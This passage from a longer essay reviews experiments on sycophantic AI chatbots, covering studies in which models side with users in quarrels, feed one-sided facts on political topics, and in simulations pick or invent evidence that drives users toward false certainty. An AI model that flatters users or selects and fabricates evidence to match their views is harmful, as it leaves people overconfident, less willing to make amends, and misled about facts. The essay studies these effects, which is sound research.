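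People with and without jobs differ in many ways, such as income and age, so something other than employment may explain the difference. Locus of control also differs from a sense of power, because someone can believe that she controls her own health without thinking that she can influence anyone else. Still, the result suggests that an assistant may feel like help to one person, such as a business owner who uses it even though she can afford to hire a copywriter, and like a replacement to another, such as a copywriter who has just lost her job.

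Whether people feel powerful may also depend on who approves the final decision. In Frank and Otterbring's experiments, the people who felt less powerful had imagined an assistant that bought the camera without asking. Shaw and Nave's participants, who became more confident, typed in every answer themselves and could always overrule the AI. If the café owner reads each of the agent's choices and clicks "approve", she may feel in charge even if she never changes anything.

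She might then come to think of the assistant's ideas as her own, which Shaw and Nave consider possible. If the assistant had given her the estimate of 200 customers for opening day, she might defend it against her friend's 120 as confidently as if she had worked it out herself. The experiments can't confirm this, since participants had no friend to disagree with. But her response would look much like the effect of power on how people take advice, even if she never felt powerful.

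## Chatbots that take the user's side in a quarrel

Suppose the café owner rearranges the weekend shifts without asking anyone, and a barista who had planned a trip stops speaking to her. The owner asks her AI assistant whether she was wrong. If it takes her side, she may decide that she owes nobody an apology, much like a boss who never considers how an order looks to the staff.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often AI models take the user's side and how this affects people. Cheng, a doctoral student at Stanford, had heard from undergraduates that many of their peers used AI for relationship advice and break-up texts (Michigan Public, *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame*, 2026). The research is about agreement and has little to do with obedience, because the AI gave opinions but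 carried out no tasks.

### How often the models approve

The researchers gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The first set was 3,027 requests for advice that newspaper columnists or Reddit users had answered. Of the human answers that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's actions, 39 per cent approved. The models' approval rate, measured the same way, was on average 48 percentage points higher.

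The second set came from AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers picked 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. One writer had hung bags of rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". The third set was 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models approved of 47 per cent of these.

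The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. This seems to be the average gap, in percentage points, on the first two sets. The relative difference is larger. On the requests for advice, the models approved about 87 per cent of the time, more than twice the human rate of 39 per cent.

Those percentages leave out most of the answers, which neither explicitly approved nor disapproved. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the full counts. GPT-4o approved in 19 per cent of all its answers to the requests for advice and disapproved in 2 per cent, while people approved in 12 per cent and disapproved in 19 per cent. None of the 11 models disapproved in more than about 7 per cent of its answers, so much of the difference between the models and people comes from how rarely the models disapproved.

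The forum posts are weaker evidence. Forum users had condemned every poster, so any disagreement with them counted as sycophancy, and random verdicts would have scored 50 per cent for sycophancy. The tests also ran between March and August 2025, on older models than most people use now.

In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the human responses used for comparison. Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes Meng's point that highly rated comments from strangers may not reflect real social life, where humans are sycophantic too. The barista's friends would probably take the barista's side, and the owner's husband might take hers. In their reply, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accepted that no single human baseline is perfect. They had chosen people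 with no stake in the quarrel because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. That seems reasonable, but the figures therefore don't show whether a chatbot flatters people more than their friends do.

### Imagined quarrels and real ones

Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how approval affects people. In the first two, with 804 and 801 participants, each participant imagined having written one of four posts from the same forum. One writer had told his parents at a family Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Another had given her cousin's teenage daughter a Cartier ring and a designer purse, which upset the girl's mother. Forum users had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, but participants didn't know that. Participants read an answer that either approved of what they had done or called it wrong. Then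 they wrote a message to the other person and filled in a questionnaire.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o in a live eight-round chat. One version of the model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", while the other had instructions to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Both had to be polite and empathic.

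The table gives the estimated difference between people given the agreeable version and people given the critical one. Trust is scored from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7. Willingness to repair combines apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing one's own behaviour.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrels, first experiment | Imagined quarrels, second experiment | Real quarrels |
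|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Wish to return to the adviser | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

For real quarrels, the 95 per cent interval was 0.81 to 1.26 for feeling in the right and −0.75 to −0.22 for willingness to repair. These intervals imply effect sizes (d) of about 0.6 and 0.26. The effects were much larger for imagined quarrels, where d was roughly 1.3 for feeling in the right in the first experiment. People may be easier to sway about a stranger's quarrel than about one of their own that they have already gone over many times.

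These are ratings, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised to anyone. The messages they wrote are slightly better evidence of how they would behave. Seventy-five per cent of those who had used the critical version apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had used the agreeable one.

Participants did not seem to notice that the agreeable version was biased. In the earlier version of the paper, 7 per cent of its users described it, unprompted, as objective or fair, compared with 8 per cent for the critical version. Stanford University (2026) suggests this is because the models rarely tell users outright that they are right. When a user admitted that they had pretended to their girlfriend to be unemployed for two years, one model replied that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

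### Tone and labels

The first experiment also varied the tone of the answers. Half were warm and informal, like a message from a close friend, and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. But a warm tone nearly eliminated the extra moral trust people placed in agreeable answers. They may have found gushing approval a bit suspect even though it still influenced them.

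In the second experiment, an AI wrote every answer, but the researchers told some participants that the answer came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed human more, by 1.09 points for moral trust. The label did not significantly change the effect of approval on feeling right or on making amends.

Both results fit poorly with the idea that a deferential assistant affects its users by making them feel powerful. Participants in these experiments gave no orders and only read one answer, often believing it came from another person who owed them nothing. Agreement was evidently enough to affect them, and the effects were larger than in the live chats.

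A simpler explanation is that people treated the answer as evidence about who was right. In the second experiment, approval had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective, which fits this explanation. But the researchers did not assign people to see the adviser as objective, and some may have called it objective because they liked the answer.

### Approval compared with condemnation

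The experiments' most serious weakness is that they had no neutral group. Every participant heard either that they were right or that they were wrong. If the café owner feels surer of herself after hearing "you did nothing wrong" than she would after "you treated your barista badly", the reassurance may have raised her confidence, or the criticism may have lowered it. The 2006 restaurant experiment on power had the same problem.

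Press reports described the comparison AI differently. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* accurately called the one in the imagined quarrels critical but polite. A *New York Times* article, reprinted as The Star's *Seeking a sounding board?* (2026), called the one in the live chats "more impartial", but that AI was instructed to find the user's behaviour unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral group, which they say is hard to create because people often read "neutral" answers as approval.

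It is also unclear whether the agreeable AI made people's judgement worse in the real quarrels. The researchers deliberately asked for conflicts in which reasonable people could take either side, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. Some participants who used the critical version may have become willing to apologise for something that was not their fault. The imagined quarrels are better evidence on this point because many strangers had already judged them, though on a forum with its own norms.

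### Whose perspective went missing

A user who refuses to apologise after hearing that she did nothing wrong looks a lot like the powerful people in the 2006 experiments, who seemed to overlook what others knew or felt. Cheng and colleagues did find that the other person's viewpoint was missing, but their evidence comes from the AI's answers, not from the users. In an exploratory analysis, the agreeable AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective (p < 0.001). According to the earlier version of the paper, it considered the other person's perspective in fewer than 10 per cent of its messages.

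Some of that difference follows from the instructions. An AI told to defend the user has little reason to mention the barista's cancelled trip, while one told to criticise the user needs it as an argument.

Participants answered questions about whether they were in the right, whether they would make amends, how much they trusted the adviser, how good its answer was and whether they would return to it. In the second experiment, they also answered questions about the adviser's objectivity and closeness. The questionnaires did not measure perspective-taking or sense of power. So the café owner may fail to think about the trip only because the assistant never brought it up, and a friend might correct that by mentioning it. In the restaurant experiment, by contrast, the story contained everything participants needed to work out what the friend knew, so any effect of power was on whether they used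 information they already had.

The chat logs contain some hints that the users themselves changed. The Star describes a man who had quarrelled with his partner over talking to his ex-girlfriend. He first admitted that he might be downplaying his partner's emotions, but a few messages later he decided that her anger was a red flag. This is only one man, though, and a persuasive friend could have changed his mind in the same way.

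A later project measured users' perspective-taking directly and found no such change. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports in a footnote a preregistered study in which 1,099 people discussed conflict scenarios with an agreeable or a neutral AI. After one conversation, the agreeable AI had not made people blame the other person more or take that person's perspective less. If the groups were of equal size, the study had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.17, so a large effect is unlikely. The result deserves more than a footnote because the study comes closest to testing whether agreement affects people as power supposedly does. It also raises the possibility that much of the difference in the earlier experiments came from the critical AI making people think about the other side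 more than they otherwise would.

### Friction and longer use

A single conversation may be too short to cause the harm that most worries Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. She told Scientific American that people who get distorted feedback gradually lose their sense of how to behave in the real social world. *Science* published her commentary, *In defense of social friction* (2026), on the same day as the paper. She uses "friction" to mean the unpleasant feedback that comes from dealing with other people, and she says we learn from it. If the barista snaps at the café owner, the owner learns to ask before changing the shifts. Executives surrounded by flatterers may miss such lessons for years.

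Perry's argument is plausible, but it predicts a slow loss of skill, which nobody can observe in a chat of eight rounds. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer study, in which they assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable AI, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. Many of these conversations involved something unwise that the user had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship. For the neutral AI, the researchers added a second step that removed approving language from its answers.

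People with the agreeable AI became less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.26). They also came closer to preferring the AI over friends and family for personal advice (d = 0.33), but they did not spend less time with other people. The lower satisfaction was associated with a narrower gap between how well the AI and other humans seemed to understand them. This explanation is based on feeling understood and does not require users to feel powerful.

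Three weeks with the agreeable AI had no detectable effect on intellectual humility (d = 0.01), and its users did not rate themselves significantly higher against the average person (d = 0.09). They rated themselves slightly higher against particular people in their lives, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.08). If agreement worked like power, one would expect it to inflate these self-ratings. Perhaps three weeks is too short, or perhaps people need to give orders as well as hear agreement. The AI also kept no memory between conversations, and an assistant that remembered a user's earlier quarrels might have a stronger effect.

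Warning users that an AI may be too agreeable may not help much. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the agreeable AI from the live chats. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered moral trust in the AI (d = −0.18) but did not significantly change how right people felt (d = −0.08, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.03) or their willingness to make amends. A small benefit remains possible. Everyone in this experiment used the agreeable AI, so it could not test the original finding that agreement makes people surer they are right.

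People may also choose agreement even when they have other options. In another of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people briefly tried the agreeable, neutral and challenging versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6 per cent wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. Many people who have just had a quarrel would therefore probably not use a setting that lets them pick a more critical assistant.

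## Chatbots that confirm the user's opinions and guesses

Cheng and colleagues found that people became surer they were in the right in a quarrel when a chatbot took their side, but quarrels seldom have a correct answer, so it is hard to tell whether people had become too sure. Research on political opinions and guessing games comes closer to measuring overconfidence. It also suggests that an agreeable chatbot makes people overconfident by giving them mostly evidence for what they already think, which has nothing to do with power.

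### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, and then rated both again. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the four versions of the chatbot. One was instructed to affirm the person's view, another to question it and suggest other perspectives, and a third had no special instructions. The fourth, for the control group, talked about owning dogs and cats.

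Because this experiment had a control group, it could separate the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism, which the quarrel experiments could not do. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with the control group, the agreeable chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. The agreeable chatbot also raised certainty by 4.04 points. These changes are small, but they followed a single short conversation about a subject on which many Americans made up their minds years ago.

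GPT-4o without special instructions did not make people's opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted that it would. This is reassuring, at least about that chatbot. It also helps answer a possible objection to the control group. Going over one's arguments might be enough to harden an opinion, and people who chatted about pets had no reason to go over their arguments about guns. But people who discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot had the chance to do so, and their opinions did not become significantly more extreme.

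The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across the experiments, people preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. The agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Of all the results, this overplacement looks most like an effect of power.

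### Facts and praise

A chatbot that agrees with someone usually both affirms her view and gives facts that support it. It might tell a supporter of gun control that her concern is admirable, and then cite figures that support her position. Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of affirmation and facts separately in their third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). One agreeable chatbot gave facts on the person's side, and another affirmed the person's view without giving facts. They divided the disagreeable chatbot in the same way.

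People who talked to the agreeable chatbot that gave facts ended up with more extreme opinions than those who talked to the disagreeable one that gave facts. The two chatbots that gave no facts produced no such difference. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts changed how extreme and certain people's opinions were, while validation made people enjoy the conversation.

This is some evidence against the idea that deference works like power. The chatbot that only affirmed people's views was the most deferential, so if being deferred to makes people surer of themselves, it should have had a clear effect on their opinions. The chatbot that supplied facts was more like a partisan newspaper, which can mislead its readers without making them feel important. Deference could still have an effect, since a few minutes of affirmation may be too little to make anyone feel powerful. But the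 result suggests that people can enjoy praise without it making them more certain.

### How selected facts mislead a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what selected evidence would do to someone who reasons perfectly. Their reasoner is Bayesian, which means that she adjusts her beliefs by exactly as much as the evidence warrants, given what she assumes about where it came from. The rule is easiest to use with odds:

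odds after a reply = odds before it × (chance of that reply if the guess is true ÷ chance of that reply if it is false)

Suppose the café owner guesses that a street near the station would be a good place for her second branch. She starts at even odds and asks her assistant five questions about the street. Each reply gives her a reason to think she is right, and she treats that reply as twice as likely if her guess is true as if it is false. Her odds therefore double with each reply, from even to 32 to 1 after the fifth, which makes her 97 per cent sure (32 ÷ 33).

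Her arithmetic is correct, and she need not be vain or stubborn to reach this figure. Her mistake is to assume that the assistant would have answered differently if the street were a bad choice. An assistant that picks reasons to fit her guess can always find some, such as passing trade on a busy street or low rent on a quiet one. She would have received five encouraging replies whether the street was a good choice or a bad one, so the correct number to multiply by is 1, and she should still be at 50 per cent.

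An impartial adviser would have helped her. If the adviser gave an encouraging reply two times in three when the street was good and one time in three when it was bad, each encouraging reply would double her odds that the street was good, and each discouraging one would halve them. Six replies about a bad street would typically include two encouraging and four discouraging ones, leaving her with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20 per cent chance, that it was good. This adviser would give five encouraging replies in a row about a bad street only once in 243 times, so she would be right to find them impressive.

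Batista and Griffiths proved a more general version. A reasoner who gets her evidence from the world settles on whichever guess fits the world best, but if a chatbot gives her what she would expect to see if her guess were true, she grows surer of that guess, whatever it was. The average belief of many such people doesn't change. If 50 café owners think the street is good, 50 think it is bad, and each gets five agreeing replies, they all end up 97 per cent sure of what they already thought. Their average belief that the street is good is still 50 per cent, and as many of them are wrong as before.

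In the model, the chatbot's replies leave people's average belief in each guess unchanged. Let p(h) be the belief in a guess h before the reply, and p(d|h) the chance of a reply d if h is true. By Bayes' rule, the belief in h after reply d is p(d|h)p(h) ÷ Σp(d|h′)p(h′), where the sum covers every possible guess h′. People voice each guess h′ with probability p(h′), and the chatbot then draws its reply as if that guess were true, so the overall chance of receiving reply d is also Σp(d|h′)p(h′). The average new belief is the belief after each reply multiplied by the chance of that reply, added up over all possible replies. The two sums cancel, leaving p(d|h)p(h) for each reply, and these terms add up to p(h) because the chances p(d|h) add up to 1.

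### The hidden rule

To test this on real people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a game from a 1960 study by the psychologist Peter Wason. Players see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and try to discover the rule behind them. Many guess something like "each number is two more than the last" and then look only for sequences that fit. In Batista and Griffiths's version, the rule was that all three numbers had to be even.

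The researchers recruited 557 people to play three rounds with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. In each round, players saw a sequence, guessed the rule behind it and rated how likely their guess was to be correct, from 0 to 100. The chatbot supplied every sequence after the first, and the researchers varied how it chose them. If someone guessed "increases by two", one version might give 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess. Another might give 2, 8, 14, which doesn't fit the guess but follows the real rule. A third took random even numbers from a list, regardless of the guess. An ordinary version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

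| How the chatbot chose sequences | Players who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To break the player's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the player's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Players who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule as those who played with the ordinary chatbot. That comparison was exploratory, but the gap of nearly 24 percentage points (95 per cent interval 13 to 34) is unlikely to be due to chance. Dropouts don't explain it either. About 16 per cent of the random group left without giving a final confidence rating, but even if none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would still have been around 25 per cent.

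One preregistered prediction was that players whose sequences fitted their guess would find the rule less often than players whose sequences broke it. They did, but the difference was not significant. The difference in confidence between the two groups was much clearer (d = 1.04), and it was about as large among players who never found the rule. The chatbot that fitted their guesses therefore left those players surer of a wrong answer. Most of the random group also failed to find the rule, but they could tell that they had failed.

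A fifth version had instructions to praise players' thinking enthusiastically but none about sequences. Of the people who played with it, 11.8 per cent found the rule, about twice the share for the ordinary chatbot. With around 100 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign here that added praise made people worse at the game.

The game is abstract and little depends on it, as Batista and Griffiths acknowledge. This is partly an advantage for the question of power, because the players had no stake in the rule and nobody to command. The numbers 8, 10, 12 still made people more confident, although it is hard to see why they would make anyone feel influential.

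### A perfect reasoner in a long conversation

Some people have come to believe extraordinary things after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. Eugene Torres, an accountant, first used one for office work and later came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to test whether this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly.

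Their simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, and starts out thinking it equally likely to be true or false. In each round, she says it is one or the other, choosing at random with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot has two new pieces of evidence, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise pointing away from it. In some rounds, the chatbot gives whichever reply best supports her stated opinion, even if it has to make something up. In the others, it reports one of the two pieces at random. She always assumes the chatbot is impartial. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy and counted the conversations in which she became at least 99 per cent sure of something false.

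Each reply multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 (3/5 ÷ 2/5), so twelve more replies for the falsehood than against it raise her confidence in it above 99 per cent. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that always pandered, because the outcome depended on the opinions she happened to voice early on and not on the evidence. Even a chatbot that pandered in one round out of ten caused significantly more of these failures than an impartial one.

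Banning falsehoods reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the user voices a false belief, each of the two true pieces of evidence has a 40 per cent chance of supporting it, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (3/5)², or 64 per cent. A chatbot that never lies but always picks the more agreeable fact can therefore support her belief in 64 per cent of those rounds, compared with 40 per cent for an impartial one. Because 64 per cent is more than half, her false belief tends to grow stronger for as long as she keeps voicing it.

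The researchers also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may pander and tries to work out how often it does. She was deceived far less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot, unless the pandering was so frequent that she noticed it. A chatbot that chose among true facts misled her more than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect. Even a perfect reasoner who knows the chatbot's strategy can go wrong, which makes it less surprising that a warning banner did so little for the people who discussed their quarrels with an agreeable AI.

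The model shows what can happen, but not how often it does. Its user has no other source of information. The café owner, by contrast, can stand outside the station for an hour and count the people who walk past, though she might not bother if she is already 97 per cent sure.

Chandra and colleagues suggest that their approach could also help explain why very powerful people sometimes seem detached from reality, since subordinates tell them what they want to hear. On that account, power distorts a leader's judgement by distorting the information she receives, even if her way of thinking stays the same. Park and colleagues' findings on chief executives don't quite fit this account, because those who received more flattery did not hear less bad news.

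### When the chatbot knows something useful

The five replies to the café owner contained no information, but real chatbots have a good deal of information and pass some of it on even when they are agreeable. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either on their own or after talking with one of two chatbots for about three minutes. One chatbot was meant to resemble ordinary products such as ChatGPT, and the other had an added instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

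Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. But it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the gap to widen. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77 per cent of the considerations were supportive, and the gap stayed about the same as without a chatbot.

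The most likely reason is that people had often overlooked the other 38 per cent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot gave them. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced their errors by 0.12 standard deviations and raised their certainty by 0.14, so they had some reason to feel surer. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further and reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not significant in every analysis. One would expect overconfidence to develop this way as a chatbot becomes more selective.

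Conlon and Schwardmann also compared three features of the conversations and found that the share of supporting arguments best predicted how a chatbot affected people's choices, while flattery was the worst predictor. This agrees with the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, although Conlon and Schwardmann did not vary the features separately. Few of their 30 decisions had much to do with people's opinions of themselves, and they accept that sycophancy may do more harm where someone's identity or ego is involved.

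A smaller experiment also found little sign that extra agreement raises confidence. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three proposals, including a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Two were sycophantic to different degrees, one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and one had no special instructions. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between versions.

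People did seem to lose confidence more often with the accuracy-minded version, in 13.9 per cent of discussions compared with 3.6 per cent for the ordinary one. The ordinary version already sided with users' stated views about 72 per cent of the time or more on three standard tests, so adding more agreement may have made little difference. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately from agreement, so people may have lost confidence because of the objections themselves or because of how the chatbot expressed them.

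### Overconfidence without power

An agreeable assistant can evidently make its users overconfident without making them feel powerful. The simulated user in the model by Chandra and colleagues has no feelings but still becomes certain of false claims. If researchers found that people who use deferential assistants are too sure of their opinions, the assistants' selection of evidence would be enough to explain it.

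Selected evidence explains the finding on self-image less well. One-sided facts about gun control could make someone too sure of her views on gun control, but they don't tell her how intelligent or empathetic she is compared with other people. Yet people who talked to the agreeable chatbots rated themselves more highly on such traits. Flattered chief executives also overrated themselves, and the power experiments suggest that a feeling of power can affect judgements unrelated to its source. A defender of the power hypothesis could reasonably say that the facts made people surer of their opinions and the deference made them rate themselves more highly.

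But a careful reasoner might revise her opinion of herself as well. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her judgement is better than average, and that a well-informed adviser would agree with 60 per cent of what people with good judgement say and 40 per cent of what others say. One agreement should raise her estimate to 60 per cent, and five in a row should raise it to 88 per cent. If the chatbot also tells her that her view shows how much she cares about others, she seems to have evidence of her empathy too. She would be making the same mistake the café owner made about the street, because the chatbot would have said something similar to almost anyone.

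Praise could also have improved people's self-esteem or mood, neither of which requires a sense of power. The change may not last either, since the study by Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks with an agreeable AI had no significant effect on such self-ratings.

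## How people treat others after, or through, working with AI

If a deferential assistant affects its users the way power does, the effect should show in how they treat other people. A café owner who has spent the morning telling her assistant to redo the menu might be short with the barista who drew the new chalkboard. She might also treat people badly through the assistant, by having it bargain with her cleaner or understate her takings. Experiments have found signs of both. But none tested whether people behave differently when the assistant sometimes refuses or objects instead of always obeying or agreeing, so the case for the power explanation depends on how well other explanations fit the results.

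### Judging a stranger's joke

In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) had participants work with a partner for two and a half minutes on a funny caption for a photo. The partner was always GPT-4, but the researchers told half the participants that it was an AI and the other half that it was a person called Alex. Everyone then rated a caption, "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant called Taylor. The two preregistered experiments recruited 1,261 people, but the second analysed only the 526 of its 761 participants who passed a comprehension check.

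In both experiments, people who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor a lower rating than those who thought they had worked with Alex (d = 0.24). With an effect of that size, about 59 per cent of the Alex group would rate the caption above the AI group's average. The gap was almost as large (d = 0.21) for a rating that Taylor would never see, so tact alone does not explain it.

In the chat logs, people who thought their partner was an AI were more demanding, by about half a standard deviation, and treated it more as a means to an end. They also had it write more captions and wrote fewer themselves. But Tey and colleagues did not measure how powerful anyone felt, and they varied the partner's label rather than its deference. The same model wrote the replies in both groups, with slightly different instructions to make it sound like an AI or a person.

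A separate group of 946 people found the two groups' captions equally funny, so the people who worked with the AI had not seen better jokes that might make Taylor's caption look poor by contrast. They had probably seen more jokes, though, and may have been tired of captions by the time they reached Taylor's. Their mood could also have contributed, since they were less warm towards the AI and may have enjoyed the task less.

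The experiments had no group that worked alone, so a few friendly minutes with Alex may have made people kinder to the next stranger, without the AI making anyone harsher. In that case, the café owner would still lose that benefit by working with an assistant instead of a colleague, but the assistant would not be making her behave like a boss.

### Cooperation after playing with a bot

In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players decide separately in each round whether to cooperate. A player earns the most by refusing while the other cooperates, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse.

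In two experiments, 4,171 Americans played ten rounds with one partner and then ten with another. The researchers told some that the first partner was a robot and others that it was a person, but it was always a simple program. The second partner was almost always a real participant.

People cooperated less with the supposed robot, and then less with the real person who came next. The odds ratio for cooperating with that person was 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.74 in the second. A ratio of 0.74 would lower a 60 per cent chance of cooperating after a supposedly human partner to about 53 per cent after a supposed robot.

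In the first experiment, people who had played with a robot were more likely to suspect that their second partner was also a robot, which could explain some of the drop. The second experiment used a different pairing method and found no such difference in suspicion, so its smaller effect is the safer estimate.

Harrell and Traeger also reported less empathic concern and perspective-taking when people dealt with bots. They measured something narrower than the effect that the 2006 experiments attributed to power, though the two sound alike. In the second experiment, people learned whether their first partner would be a robot or a person, then rated seven statements before play began, including one about feeling compassionate and one about trying to see the world through the partner's eyes. Scores were 0.91 points lower when the partner was a robot.

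People unsurprisingly make less effort to take the perspective of "Robot M". They answered before the game started, so nothing the robot did can have caused the drop, and their answers don't show that they became worse at understanding humans. People who reported more empathy for the first partner cooperated more with the second. Adjusting for that empathy moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, which reduced the effect by about a third on the logarithmic scale. But people who feel compassion even for a robot are probably kinder to strangers anyway.

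Harrell and Traeger varied how accommodating the bots were, though the bots did not take orders or express opinions and so were not deferential in the usual sense. Some always cooperated, however badly the player behaved; some always refused; some chose at random; and some played tit for tat, copying the player's previous move. People took more advantage of the bots that always cooperated when they thought they were playing a robot.

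Players whose first partner gave way to them cooperated more with the next person than players whose first partner had chosen at random. The odds ratios were 1.86 and 1.60 in the two experiments, although in the second the benefit faded within a few rounds. The ratios were higher after tit for tat, which punishes selfishness (3.11 and 1.93), but the intervals overlap. If being indulged worked like power, the indulged players should have treated the next person worse. The results therefore count against the broad idea that any partner who gives way makes people selfish, but they don't rule out an effect of giving orders.

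### Seeing people as less human

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, proposed a different kind of spillover. When an AI seems to have feelings, people see machines and humans as more alike. Because they still consider the machine less human than a person, they come to see people in general as less human.

In one of the five main experiments, 280 people read an article that described AI's grasp of emotions as either astonishing or limited. They then placed AI and an ordinary person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human). Those who had read that AI's abilities were astonishing placed AI at 41 and the person at 78, compared with 27 and 83 in the other group. Everyone also read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card to receive if they won a draw. Sixty-five per cent of those who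 had read about astonishing abilities chose Amazon, compared with 52 per cent of the other group.

In another experiment, 331 people read about a virtual customer service assistant and could donate a 25-cent bonus to support the mental health of human staff. Of those who read that the assistant could adapt to customers' emotions, 37 per cent donated, compared with 50 per cent of those who read that it could write summaries of customers' details. The first group may have donated less often because they saw the staff as less human, or because they thought an assistant that calms angry customers would make the staff's work easier.

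Participants in these experiments read about AI or watched a video of a robot, and none of them gave it orders. Kim and McGill did not vary how deferential the AI or robot was, but in one experiment they checked whether a desire for power could explain their results. People who had watched a robot dance were more willing to support measures such as replacing factory workers' meals with shakes than people who had watched it do parkour (d = 0.38). The two groups did not differ significantly in their desire for power. That is not the same as feeling powerful, but watching a robot dance is unlikely to increase either.

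Whether an AI made people seem less human depended on its abilities. The effect reversed when the dancing robot was also described as able to see infrared and X-rays, presumably because people then saw robots and humans as different kinds of thing. An AI that was good at medical diagnosis but had no emotional skills did not make people seem less human.

By this account, the café owner should worry more about an assistant that sounds caring than about one that is only clever. The theory that power works through social roles also predicts a larger effect from a humanlike assistant, so finding a larger effect would not favour either explanation.

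### Habits of speech

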